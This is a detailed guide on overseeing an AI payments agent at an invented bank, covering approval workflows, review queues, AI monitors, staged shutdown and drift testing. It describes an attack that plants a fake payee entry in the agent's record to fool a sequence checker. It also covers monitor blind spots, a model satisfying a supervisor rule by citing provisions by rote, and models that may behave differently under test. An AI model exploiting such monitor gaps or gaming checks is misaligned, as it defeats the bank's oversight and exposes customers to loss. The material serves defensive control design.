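A sequence check can use only what the bank records. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed stored agent runs from public security tests through a sequence checker. The runs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times. The largest collection, which includes the banking tasks, had no approvals, so a rule against payments without approval flagged every payment in it, legitimate or not. On banking tasks, the full set of rules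 caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

More detailed records reduced false alarms. On its own, the rule against unapproved transfers flagged 44% of harmless runs. When the researchers limited it to payees that did not appear in earlier account data, it flagged 24%, but the share of attacks caught also dropped from 79% to 70%. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 25 harmless banking runs.

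Attackers can also write into the record. When the researchers planted one line that looked like a directory entry, the checker accepted the attacker's account as a known payee in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if it came from a lookup the agent had actually made. The trick stopped working, and the checker caught as many attacks as before. The new rule would still fail if the attacker controlled the lookup tool.

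Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source of the data, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and whether the source is trusted. All of these are available when the agent calls a tool, so they are easy to record then. Adding them later may be impossible.

Closed products from suppliers make some of these records unavailable. Wang and colleagues note that some frameworks for building agents let outside software observe many internal steps, while simple connections to a supplier's model mainly show the actions. How much this matters depends on the check:

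| Check | Records it needs | What a closed product may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvals before a payment | Payment identifier, approvers, times | Little, since the bank's own systems hold these |
| Running total | Amount, customer, receiving account, time | Little, if every payment passes the enforcement point |
| Search before a refund | The lookup, its result, the charge | Searches that run inside the product |
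| Recount of exceptions | Every exception and the reason for each removal | Exceptions that the product has removed |
| Comparison with the original file | The original documents and each summary | Summaries that pass between components |

A bank can therefore still enforce approvals and totals on a product it cannot see into. It can also search for the shop's refund itself, at the enforcement point, instead of relying on the product. Authority creep and context collapse are much harder to find, because the evidence may never leave the supplier's system. An insurer that buys a closed underwriting product should contractually require the supplier to keep every removed exception and intermediate summary, and to hand them over on request.

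The contract should also specify the format. The most obvious candidate, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, is still in "Development" status, so its field names may change. If a field is renamed, a check that looks for an approval under the old name will not find it and will hold legitimate payments or, if the bank has set it to fail open, let unapproved ones through.

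## Send actions to people, and restrict or stop the agent

Holding a payment protects the bank only if someone makes a good decision about it. The check with a 2% false positive rate sends about 209 payments a day to staff, and the fixed rules hold others, such as refunds above £2,500. A busy person must be able to make this decision well dozens of times a day. The bank also needs a way to take powers away from the agent when a problem affects more than one payment.

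### Say who decides, on what evidence and by when

The Financial Stability Board's June draft lists six common forms of "human oversight": people approve every decision, step in only where necessary, respond to alerts from a monitoring AI, set the agent's limits, stop the system, or hear appeals from customers. Certavixx Technologies (2026), in its *Response to Consultation*, objects that nobody can implement or examine a control described only as "human oversight" until the firm says which form it means. The payments agent needs a mixture. Staff approve held payments one by one, set limits for the other 9,800 or so, can stop the agent at any time, and hear appeals from customers whose refunds the bank refused.

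For held payments, the invented bank might write this:

| Held payment | Who decides | Longest wait | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund flagged by the score | One fraud reviewer | 4 hours | Goes to the duty manager, then expires |
| Refund above £2,500 | One payments supervisor | 1 working day | Goes to the duty manager, then expires |
| Refund soon after a change of payout details | A fraud reviewer who has called the customer on the old number | 1 working day | Expires, and staff contact the customer |
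| Transfer above £10,000 | Two people from different teams | 1 hour | Expires |

The Board says reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A reviewer who can approve alone but needs a manager's agreement to refuse has little authority. A reviewer whose bonus depends on cases closed per hour has an incentive to approve. The Board also recommends that people other than its designers monitor an AI system after launch, and it suggests dual authorisation for agents' transactions above a certain value.

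The reviewer should first see facts from the bank's records. For the sofa refund, these are the two charges, the result of the search for a refund from the shop, the receiving account, the date the payout details last changed, and the reason for the hold. The agent's explanation should come last, or only after the reviewer has recorded a first opinion. An agent that has misread a case will usually still explain it fluently, and a tired reviewer may accept the explanation.

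A payment should never be approved by default when no reviewer responds. Otherwise, a fraudster could send requests at 3:00 in the morning and wait. Letting requests expire also hurts some customers, because most held refunds are legitimate and some people need the money that day. For this reason, the first two rows send the request to a duty manager before it expires, and the bank should tell the customer that a person is reviewing the refund.

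### Approve one exact payment, once

Like a SAGE-Fin receipt, a reviewer's approval should cover only one exact payment, and the bank should also make sure that the agent can use it only once. If a reviewer approves the £2,000 sofa refund at 14:20, this works as follows:

1. The enforcement point lists the customer, the original charge, the amount, the receiving account and a unique payment identifier, and computes a fingerprint of the whole list.
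2. The reviewer sees exactly those fields and approves them. The bank's software stores the approval with the fingerprint, the reviewer's name and an expiry time of, say, 15:00.
3. Just before payment, the enforcement point computes the fingerprint again from the request it is about to send. If a single digit of the account number has changed, the fingerprints differ and the payment returns to the queue.
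4. The enforcement point marks the approval as used in the same uninterrupted operation that releases the payment. A second request with the same approval fails.

If the payment system doesn't respond after step 4, the bank cannot tell whether the money left. It should look up that identifier in the payment system, because requesting a new approval and trying again could pay the customer twice.

### Let the agent ask for help, but don't depend on it

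The agent may also escalate a case itself because it is unsure. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) treats this as a measurable skill. Each test task is a compliance question based on the FCA's handbook, with a label for whether the agent should answer it or pass it to a qualified person. Questions to pass on include requests for legal opinions and demands for a guarantee. A fixed-rule supervisor outside the agent blocks any answer that cites no handbook provision, and forces escalation when a question triggers principles about competence or uncertainty.

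In a first run of 12 tasks, the supervisor raised recall, the share of cases needing escalation that reached a person, from 0 to 0.67 and cut the rate of unsafe actions from 0.33 to 0.08. These rates probably represent two correct escalations out of three, and one unsafe action instead of four. Two successes in three are compatible with a true recall anywhere between about 9% and 99%. The baseline was a simple word-matching program that never escalated correctly, so almost any supervisor would have improved on it. Sarkar also generated the labels from templates, without a compliance expert.

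Two later runs used a small language model on 8 tasks, with the same code, settings and random seed. The untrained model's recall was 1.0 in the first run and 0.5 in the second. Training the model to give better answers appeared to halve recall in the first run and double it in the second. The supervisor never intervened in either run, because the model satisfied the rule by citing a provision every time it answered, and when it failed to escalate, it rarely reached a final answer to check.

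Sarkar presents this instability as the main finding. To measure its agent's recall to within 10 percentage points, a bank would need about 85 cases that call for escalation, or about 340 tasks if about a quarter call for escalation, as in Sarkar's set. Until it has that measurement, the bank should accept the agent's own requests for help but also set its own escalation triggers at the enforcement point.

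### Size the review queue

A flagged payment takes longer to review than a random one, because the reviewer has to look into the reason for the flag. Reviewing 209 payments a day at 5 minutes each takes 17.4 hours. If each reviewer works on cases for 7.5 hours of a shift, two reviewers can handle 180 payments a day, so the backlog grows by 29 a day. Three reviewers can handle 270, which leaves some room for busy hours and difficult cases.

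If the false positive rate rises from 2% to 3%, the check flags about 309 payments a day and three reviewers are no longer enough. A small change to the check, or a shopping holiday that makes harmless payments look unusual, could cause this increase overnight. An attacker could also overload reviewers deliberately by sending hundreds of suspicious but harmless requests, so that they rush their review of the harmful one. The bank should therefore limit how many open requests each customer can have, and order the queue by expected loss and deadline instead of arrival time.

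When the queue is too long, managers will be tempted to raise the review threshold or tell staff to work faster. Raising the threshold openly is better, because the bank can calculate how many harmful payments it expects to let through. If reviewers instead halve their time per case, the bank doesn't know how many more harmful payments they will miss.

### What inattention costs

The check flags about 9.5 of the 10 harmful payments a day. Reviewers who catch 80% of those flagged stop 7.6, while reviewers who catch 40% stop 3.8. The difference costs £7,600 a day, which is six times the daily cost of the reviews and adds up to about £2.8 million a year.

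If reviewers catch only 40% of the harmful payments they see, the total daily cost rises from about £6,100 with attentive reviewers to nearly £13,700. Blocking every flagged payment would cost about £9,000, so the bank would do better without the reviewers. On these figures, review is cheaper than blocking only if reviewers catch at least 65% of the harmful payments they see.

Catch rates below 65% are quite plausible. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. At that rate, the bank's reviewers would stop only 1.3 of its 9.5. The testers were reviewing a coding agent's commands, so the figure may not carry over to fraud staff with good records in front of them. But the bank's queue also encourages inattention, because more than 95% of flags are false alarms and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is almost always right.

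The Board uses the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in a system's output, and Certavixx Technologies describes formal oversight that has decayed into routine approval. Neither gives a figure for how often this happens. The Board suggests looking for reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations. This would identify someone who approves everything, but it cannot measure how well reviewers judge which payments to refuse. Two reviewers who each refuse 50 payments a month would look the same, even if one picked them almost at random.

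Seeded test cases measure reviewers' skill directly. The bank adds known harmful payments to the queue and counts how many each reviewer refuses. Airport security similarly shows screeners fake images of weapons in real bags. If each of the three reviewers gets 5 seeded cases a shift, each has completed 100 after 20 shifts. A reviewer who truly catches 80% will usually score between 72 and 88, and one who catches 40% between 30 and 50. The 15 cases add 75 minutes of work a day in total.

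Seeding may also improve attention, because it raises the share of harmful cases in the queue from 4.5% to about 11%. The bank should test this instead of assuming it, for example by seeding one team's queue heavily for a month and another's lightly, then comparing how many real harmful payments each team stopped. A few precautions matter:

- The enforcement point must recognise a seeded case and never pay it, whatever the reviewer decides.
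- The cases must include recent kinds of fraud and mistakes by the agent. Copies of last year's fraud only measure whether reviewers remember last year.
- Someone should recheck a sample of refusals, because a reviewer can get a perfect score by refusing everything.

The Board recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions, and seeded cases give the bank something to reward.

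### Have people approve rules instead of payments

The fraud agent in the Board's case study avoids much of this problem because people approve its rules rather than its individual decisions. The bank already monitored more than 80 million signals a day from transactions, card and online payments, and digital banking. Its own staff built the agent on top of this monitoring system in three months. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% while analysts still approved every rule.

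Bolster, a security vendor, identifies the bank as Commonwealth Bank of Australia. On its blog, Bolster attributes the fall in losses to the bank's detection technology, which is broader than the agent.

The division of labour is still a good one because a single rule can affect thousands of payments, so a few careful decisions can replace many hurried ones. Analysts can also test a rule on past payments before deciding whether to approve it. Suppose the invented bank's agent proposes holding every refund to a payout account that another customer has used in the past month. A replay of the previous 30 days might show that the rule would have held 600 payments, 45 of them harmful. An analyst can spend an hour on that decision, which is only as long as it takes to review 12 payments at 5 minutes each.

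A mistake in a rule can affect many payments, for example by blocking every refund to a joint account until someone notices. Analysts can also approve rules out of habit, and the case study does not report how many proposed rules they rejected. This approach cannot replace payment reviews entirely, because someone still has to decide what to do with the payments that a rule holds.

### The dispute over AI that monitors AI

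The Board accepts that people cannot watch agents in real time at scale. In its June draft, it says AI monitoring "may become warranted", with people responding to automated alerts. The Asian Banker reported this more strongly, as a recommendation to supplement human oversight with AI that monitors other AI. It also reported that some members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of market regulators, are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems' performance.

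Certavixx Technologies, which promotes its own approach to AI assurance, agrees that AI may monitor AI, but only if the monitor is structurally independent of the agent, with separate accountability and no shared incentives. The company warns that if the monitor shares models, data or dependencies with the agent, it may share the agent's mistakes, and the firm loses its independent challenge without noticing.

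Suppose a second language model reviews the payments agent's work and catches 95% of harmful payments. On average, it misses 0.5 of the day's 10, which costs £1,000. But if 3 of the 10 come from a mistake both models make, such as accepting a certain kind of forged receipt, the monitor misses all 3, plus 5% of the other 7. That is 3.35 payments, which costs £6,700. If the bank's test cases contain no forged receipts of that kind, the monitor will still score 95% in testing.

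A bank can reduce the overlap between the two models' mistakes by choosing a second model from another supplier, giving it facts from the bank's records instead of the agent's summary, and having a separate team run it. A different supplier alone may not be enough, since rival models are trained on much of the same text. The bank can measure the overlap by giving both models the same 1,000 difficult cases. If each gets 100 wrong and the mistakes are unrelated, they should share about 10. If they share 60, the second model is a much weaker check than its accuracy suggests.

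Requiring the monitor to be independent of the agent is reasonable, but complete independence is probably unattainable, and insisting on it could leave a bank with no monitor. A monitor that shares some of the agent's mistakes still catches others. As with the risk scores, the bank should use it only to add holds and alerts. The Board says that the firm and its staff remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring, so someone also has to test the monitor with seeded cases.

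### Restrict the agent in steps

If the agent itself has a fault, reviewing payments one by one is too slow. Wang and colleagues propose four levels of containment before shutdown. Applied to the payments agent, they look like this:

| Step | What changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | The agent keeps working, with more logging and human checks on risky decisions | Most bad payments still go out |
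| No new plans | The agent finishes current cases but starts no others | The current cases may be the bad ones |
| Fewer tools | The agent loses the payment tool but can read accounts and draft refunds | It can still mislead customers or staff |
| Isolation | The agent works with simulated tools that return realistic answers | Real customers wait unless staff take over their cases |
| Shutdown | The agent stops completely | Half-finished work has no owner |

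Isolation lets the bank observe what the agent would have done without letting it act. But the bank has to simulate every tool, including the one that sends messages. Otherwise the agent could receive a simulated payment confirmation and tell a real customer that the money is on its way. If the agent has handed work to other agents, those agents need the same restrictions, or one of them could still make the payment.

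Wang and colleagues reserve emergency shutdown for critical violations that milder steps have failed to contain. One reason is that stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause losses. Suppose a trading agent buys £10 million of shares and is about to sell stock index futures to hedge against a general fall in the market. If the firm shuts the agent down between the two trades, a 2% fall in the market would cost it about £200,000. A kill function that cancels all unexecuted orders can cause the same loss by cancelling the sale of the futures. The firm should have a trader ready to take over the position, or let through orders that only reduce its risk. Stopping an agent that supervises risk can also leave a whole trading desk unsupervised.

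Payments need a faster response because a wrong refund may be unrecoverable, while a late one is only annoying. The agent sends about seven payments a minute. At £2,000 each, a fault that sent them all to the wrong accounts would lose the bank about £14,000 a minute, or £140,000 during ten minutes of closer monitoring. If there are signs of a serious fault, the bank should skip the first two steps and remove the payment tool at once. It can keep the milder steps for weak signals, such as a small rise in complaints. Any fraud reviewer on duty should be able to remove the tool, but restoring it should require two senior people.

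The bank also has to practise stopping the agent. Stephen T, who responded to the Board's consultation independently, asks for tested deactivation as a control that supervisors can examine. Certavixx Technologies argues that strength in other areas cannot make up for an untested emergency stop. It also points out that none of the Board's case studies shows anyone using a kill switch, even in a test. A useful drill measures the time between the order to stop and the last payment that leaves the bank. The bank should also run it at night, when the person who knows the system best is probably not working.

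### Stop the payments agent with 40 payments in progress

At 14:00, a reviewer notices that several refunds have gone to accounts their customers don't recognise, and removes the agent's payment tool. At that moment, 40 payments are in progress:

| State at 14:00 | Payments | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is still gathering facts | 12 | Gives the cases to staff, with the original records |
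| A person has yet to approve the payment | 9 | Keeps the hold and has staff check the case from the beginning |
| The enforcement point has allowed the payment but not sent it | 6 | Cancels the payment and any approval |
| The payment system has received it but not confirmed it | 8 | Asks what happened, using the payment identifier |
| The money has left but the customer has no message yet | 5 | Checks the account, then informs the customer or tries to recover the money |

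The enforcement point first has to block all new payments from this agent, and then cancel every unused approval. If it leaves the approvals valid, a reviewer who hasn't heard about the stop could approve one of the nine held payments at 14:03 and the money would leave. The bank should also save the traces before anyone restarts the software, because a restart may delete the record of what the agent was doing.

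The eight unconfirmed payments are the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the payment system later shows that six went through and two did not. If staff had assumed that all eight had failed and sent them again, the bank would have paid six customers twice, an extra £12,000 at £2,000 each. Staff should leave an unconfirmed payment alone until the payment system shows whether it went through.

Once that answer arrives, the bank knows that 11 payments have left and 29 have not. It checks the 11 first, because the chance of recovering the money falls every minute. It should also check payments from before 14:00, because the fault probably began earlier. If it began at 13:00, the agent may have sent about 400 payments in that hour, ten times the 40 in progress.

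New requests keep arriving at about 417 an hour. Even at two minutes each, they need 14 people working without a break. The three reviewers can handle 90 an hour in total, so the backlog grows by more than 300 an hour. The bank can bring in other trained staff, put customers who urgently need the money first, and let ordinary software without a language model pay the simplest cases, such as duplicate charges under £100 on accounts the bank verified long ago. DIGIT lists workforce deskilling among the risks in the Board's final report. Deskilling would matter here because staff who have not handled a refund from start to finish for two years will be slow and may forget to search for the shop's refund.

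After the bank finds and fixes the cause, it should restart the agent gradually rather than give it the whole backlog at full speed. It can start with limits of £100 a refund and 20 refunds an hour, have staff check every payment for the first few hours, and raise the limits as results come in. The agent should restart each interrupted case from current records, because the shop may have returned the customer's money during the stop, or staff may already have paid her.

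## Test on fixed cases whether the agent has changed

The bank shut the agent down at 14:00 only because a reviewer noticed the wrong accounts, probably an hour after the fault began. The bank can find some faults sooner by giving the agent the same test cases every day and comparing its actions with earlier results. Since the cases stay the same, a real difference must come from the agent or from something it depends on. But an unchanged agent also varies from one run to the next, so the bank first has to measure that variation.

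### What can change without the bank deciding it

- The supplier can put a new model behind an unchanged name, or add a filter or hidden instructions to the old model.
- The supplier can update its serving software, which runs the model on its computers.
- A colleague can edit a document that the agent looks up, such as the refund policy.
- Another team can change a tool's output. If the ledger starts to return amounts in pence, the £2,000 sofa becomes 200,000.

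### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Temperature is a setting that divides a language model's scores for the possible next words before the software converts them to probabilities. Suppose the word that starts a search for the shop's refund scores 2 points more than the word that starts a payment, and every other word has a negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the search 88% of the time. At 0.2, the gap becomes 10 points, and it picks the search 99.995% of the time. At zero, the software takes the word with the highest score.

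This should make the model repeatable, but the scores vary slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. On a computer, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to server load. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of addition, so the bank's request can get slightly different scores when the server is busy. The model picks a different word only when the top two words are nearly tied, but one different word can change the rest of the output.

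Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large model (235 billion parameters) 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With software that keeps the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. That software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process a batch of requests in a separate test on a smaller model. A bank can make this change on its own servers, but with a hosted model it depends on the supplier to do so.

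### How repeatable models are on financial work

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured this variation on financial tasks. Despite the title, they studied differences between repeated runs, not change over time. Five models answered questions about three American banks' annual filings, wrote short client summaries in a fixed format, and turned plain-English questions into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at each of two temperatures, for 480 runs in total. Two outputs counted as identical only if every character matched. At temperature zero, the shares of identical outputs were:

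| Model | Filing questions | Client summaries | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 (8 billion) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

A score of 12.5% is only two of 16 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%. Even for the perfect scores, the true rate could be as low as 81%.

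The evidence doesn't support Khatchadourian and Franco's conclusion that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work and that the largest are unsuitable. They tested only one model above 70 billion parameters, and Thinking Machines made a model twice that size fully repeatable by changing the serving software. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes the Granite models. An exact match is also the wrong standard for a payments agent, because a reworded message to the customer is harmless if the payment is right. The study did not include closed models from the leading suppliers, which most agents use, so its percentages are a poor guide to how a current agent would behave. A bank can still repeat the method cheaply on its own model.

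A later study, Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), is closer to what the bank needs because it covers agents with tools, including some on hosted models. It analysed 2,957 runs on two invented tasks: triaging compliance alerts and handling errors in financial data. On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but it used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Some of these differences are harmless, such as two lookups in a different order, but others are not. In one case, a trade had a negative price and all three runs ended with a decision to quarantine the record, but only one called the tool that escalates to a person.

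Conversely, on three compliance cases, a smaller GPT-OSS model always used the same tools in the same order but reached different decisions. The bank therefore has to compare both the tool sequence and the decisions. It also has to compare the details of each call, because two payment requests can use the same tool but name different accounts.

Agreement between runs can also be misleading. One model in the study scored 100% because it never called a tool. When the test software could not find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, so some of the matching decisions may have come from the software. In *DFAH-Bench* (2026), Khatchadourian adds that runs will still agree if the recording software always omits the same information.

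The rate of full agreement also depends on how many times each case is run. If an agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time and the same alternative answer the other 10%, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. A bank that goes from three runs to eight will therefore see agreement fall even if the agent hasn't changed.

### Evidence that hosted models change

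Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With the marks removed, the share that worked rose from 52% to 70%. The June version was better at programming, but its formatting would have broken software that expected bare code, and an agent's tool calls can break in the same way.

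GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in the June version, which called almost every number composite. Half the numbers in the test were prime. If all of them had been composite, the June version would have seemed nearly perfect. Likewise, a bank that tests its agent only on forbidden payments could think the agent has improved when it has started refusing every payment.

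These were two dated versions, so the comparison shows how much an update can change, but not that a supplier made one secretly. A more recent study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), compared results from different months under a single model name, ChatGPT-5. In October 2025 a simulated user with strange or conspiratorial ideas talked to the model, starting with the same 14 opening messages that an earlier project had used in August. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour. By October helpful behaviour was more common than harmful behaviour. GPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both months, which makes it less likely that a difference in testing caused the reversal.

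A bank would probably not use that model name for payments. OpenAI documents it as pointing to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, and most business customers use other names. The test shows how much behaviour can change under a model name like that in two months, but not how often the versions businesses use change.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports how often hosted models appeared to change in hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months. Each endpoint is one model as hosted by one supplier. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 15% of them. All but three affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so using an open model doesn't guarantee stability if another company hosts it. Two hosting companies declined to give details of the suspected changes, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

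The method requests a single token and tracks the probabilities that the supplier reports for it, at an estimated cost of $0.14 a year. For suppliers that hide these probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts on which two possible next tokens are nearly tied, so that even a tiny change in the model alters how often each appears. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of prompts for every model, which removes the need to search for special ones. A bank could run such a check every hour as a cheap alarm. But a harmless change can set it off, and it cannot show whether the agent now handles refunds worse, so the bank also needs to test the agent on its own cases.

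### Run a null test first

A null test compares two sets of results from the same unchanged agent, so any difference it measures is noise. Chen and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on GPT-3.5 with an opinion survey. The model changed 27% of its answers between March and June. Two runs of the same version disagreed on only 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June, so most of the 27% was a real change.

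Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, extended this idea by asking two small open models 30 questions per topic, each in six wordings, on topics such as whether they would accept being shut down. Two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the main topic. With that much noise, the test could detect a change 80% of the time only if the change was at least about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and topic. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

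Several of his findings affect how a bank should design its test:

- The model that scored the answers caused only 2% to 16% of the noise, so extra questions help more than a better scorer.
- Results for the same model differed by up to 3 points between servers. Two runs in the same hour would therefore understate the normal variation.
- In a preliminary run, the average over seven topics barely moved while one topic fell by about 18 points. The bank should set a separate tolerance for each kind of case.
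- Reasoning before answering can hide a change. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, its score on the main topic fell by 1 point, which was within the noise. With reasoning off, it fell by 30.

The last result matters if the bank or its supplier shortens the model's reasoning to save money. The bank should test the agent with the reasoning setting it uses live, and repeat the test with less reasoning before anyone lowers that setting. Kaplan caused the changes deliberately by retraining and did not test suppliers' updates, so the size of the effect in a large commercial model is unknown.

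### The procedure with 200 cases

The invented bank could proceed like this:

1. Choose 200 cases, mostly from past traces with the names and account numbers replaced. In this example, 120 are routine refunds, 50 are borderline cases that a person should decide, and 30 are forbidden payments. In 24 of the routine cases the shop has already paid the customer back, so skipping the search leads to a wrong payment.
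2. Build a test copy of the bank's systems, with accounts that return to the same state before each run. Use the current policy documents and tool software, and make sure that no payment can leave.
3. Run each case five times, spread over the day. Record the decision, every tool call with its details, and the reply to each call.
4. For the null test, do this on ten days without changing the agent. That takes 10,000 runs, about as many as one day of live payments.
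5. Set a tolerance for each group from the variation over those ten days.
6. Rerun the set every day, and also after any notice from a supplier, change to a policy document or release of a tool.

The bank should always compare each day with the original ten days. If it compared each day only with the day before, an agent that changed slightly every week would never raise an alarm.

Suppose the null test gives these results:

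| Group | Runs a day | What the bank counts | Normal result | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | Searches skipped | 6 on average | 14 or more |
| Borderline | 250 | Cases sent to a person | 200 on average, usually 188 to 212 | Below 182 or above 218 |
| Forbidden | 150 | Payments requested | None in ten days | 1 or more |

The first two alarms are set about three standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread, is about 2.4 for skipped searches and 6 for borderline cases. A limit of two standard deviations would cause a false alarm in one group or another about once every eleven days, and staff might start to ignore the alarms. With the wider limit, an unchanged agent sets off the routine alarm on fewer than one day in 250.

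The wider limit still catches fairly small changes. If the agent starts to skip 3% of searches instead of 1%, the alarm has about an 86% chance of going off on the first day. If the agent skips 2%, the alarm goes off on only about a third of days, but the chance of at least one alarm within a week is about 93%. The test is less sensitive for the borderline group. If the share of those cases sent to a person falls from 80% to 70%, the bank notices on about four days in five.

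One Tuesday, the agent skips 31 searches. The other two groups are normal. Only about six of the 31 refunds are wrong, because in the other cases the shop had not paid. If the bank had recorded only the decisions, the signal would have been much weaker.

The bank runs the routine cases again and gets 29, so this is not chance. It then repeats them with saved copies of last month's documents and tool replies, and the count drops to 7, which means the model is probably not the cause. (If the agent makes a call that has no saved reply, the test should report an error, because an invented reply could change what the agent does next.) Staff compare the traces and find that the ledger team added the field "refund status: none" to each charge on Monday. The field covers only refunds from the bank, but the agent takes it to mean that the shop has not paid a refund either, so it skips the search.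 The ledger team renames the field, and the bank reruns the cases before it closes the alarm.

If the count had stayed high with the saved replies, the bank would have suspected the model or its serving software and asked the supplier. Meanwhile, it could have taken away the agent's payment tool.

The daily test adds 1,000 runs to about 10,000 live cases, so it raises the model bill by roughly a tenth. With the same budget, the bank could run 1,000 different cases once each. This would cover more situations, but running each case five times makes it easier to see which cases have changed. A bank could reasonably start with repeats, then shift towards more cases with fewer repeats once it knows where its agent is unstable.

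### What fixed cases miss

Fixed cases cannot show how the agent handles new kinds of request. If fraudsters start sending forged delivery notes in June, a test set from March will contain none, and the agent can pass the test every day while paying the fraudsters. The bank needs statistics on live traffic to notice this. It should then add such cases to the test set as a separate group with its own null test, so that the old results stay comparable.

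The test also loses its value if staff tune the agent to it. Suppose the agent fails 12 of the 200 cases, and a developer rewords its instructions until it passes all of them. The new wording may fix the general fault or only those 12 cases. A separate team should therefore keep perhaps 50 more cases that the developers never see. If the score rises on the visible cases but not on the hidden ones, the developers have probably fitted the agent to the test.

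A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Kaplan's two judge models rated his questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. Answers to the most test-like questions did not change less than answers to the others, which is mildly reassuring, but he could not rule out a model deliberately hiding a change. Cases from real traces are probably harder to recognise than questions written as tests.

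### Pin the model version, and plan for its retirement

Pinning means requesting one dated version of a model instead of a name that the supplier can switch to another version. In Khatchadourian's records, for example, the name of Claude Sonnet 4 ends in 20250514, for 14 May 2025. A payments agent should use a pinned version wherever the supplier offers one, because pinning removes the most obvious cause of unannounced change and costs nothing.

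However, pinning the model's name does not keep everything around the model constant. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a fault that Anthropic reported in September 2025. An error in the software that picks the next word caused strange output from Claude, but only for certain batch sizes. Pinning the name would not have prevented that. The bank's own documents and tools can also change, as the ledger did.

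Pinning a model version also keeps its weaknesses. Chen and colleagues found that a well-known trick for getting models to answer questions they should refuse worked on GPT-4 78% of the time in March 2023 and 31% in June. A bank that had stayed on the March version would have remained more vulnerable to that trick.

Suppliers also retire old versions, so pinning a hosted model only postpones the change. The contract should require notice of retirement and a period in which both versions are available. The null test alone takes ten days, and the bank then needs time to try the new version beside the old one and fix what breaks. A month's notice would be tight, and three months seems a more sensible minimum. Alternatively, the bank can run an open-weight model on its own servers and keep the files. No supplier can then change or withdraw the model, but the bank has to maintain the servers and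 decide when the model has become too old to be safe.

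## Watch live traffic for changes in behaviour and results

A test on fixed cases cannot show the bank that its customers have changed, or that payments which looked right were wrong. For that, the bank needs statistics on live cases. These cover the cases coming in, what the agent does with them, and how they turn out:

| What changes | Example | What it may mean | When the bank can know |
|---|---|---|---|
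| Incoming cases | Claims for undelivered goods double | A shop has collapsed, or fraudsters have a new story | Within hours |
| The agent's actions | Fewer cases go to a person | A model, tool or document has changed, or the cases have | Within a day |
| Outcomes | More refunds turn out to be wrong | The agent makes more mistakes, or fraudsters are getting past it | After weeks |

### Compare outcomes at the same age

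Outcomes matter most, but the bank learns them last. It can take weeks to learn that a refund was wrong, usually because the customer complains or the shop successfully contests the chargeback (the bank's claim to get the money back). Lenders wait even longer. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 100 new borrowers with a 5% average probability of default over the next year. The lender can compare this prediction with the actual number of defaults only after 12 months.

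This delay can make an agent appear to be improving when it is getting worse. Suppose about 17 wrong payments a week get past the bank's checks, and a fault then doubles that to 34. If the bank learns of 20% of wrong payments within a week and 90% within four weeks, it will know of about 15 from a week last month, before the fault, but only about 7 from the latest week.

The bank should therefore compare each week's payments with earlier weeks' payments at the same age. One week after payment, it normally knows of 3 or 4 wrong payments, and now it knows of 7. That is a warning, but chance alone would produce 7 or more in about one week in 17. The bank needs roughly a month to be sure, and by then the fault has cost an extra £136,000.

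Software can count actions that lead to wrong payments, such as skipping the search for the shop's refund, in every trace on the same day. This is more useful than having staff investigate a random sample of payments, which would not help much because only about one in 4,000 of the payments that go out is wrong.

### Measure a shift in the mix of actions

Lenders have the same problem, so they check whether current applicants still resemble the ones on which they built the model. Their usual measure is the population stability index. It compares the share of cases in each category now with the share in a baseline period:

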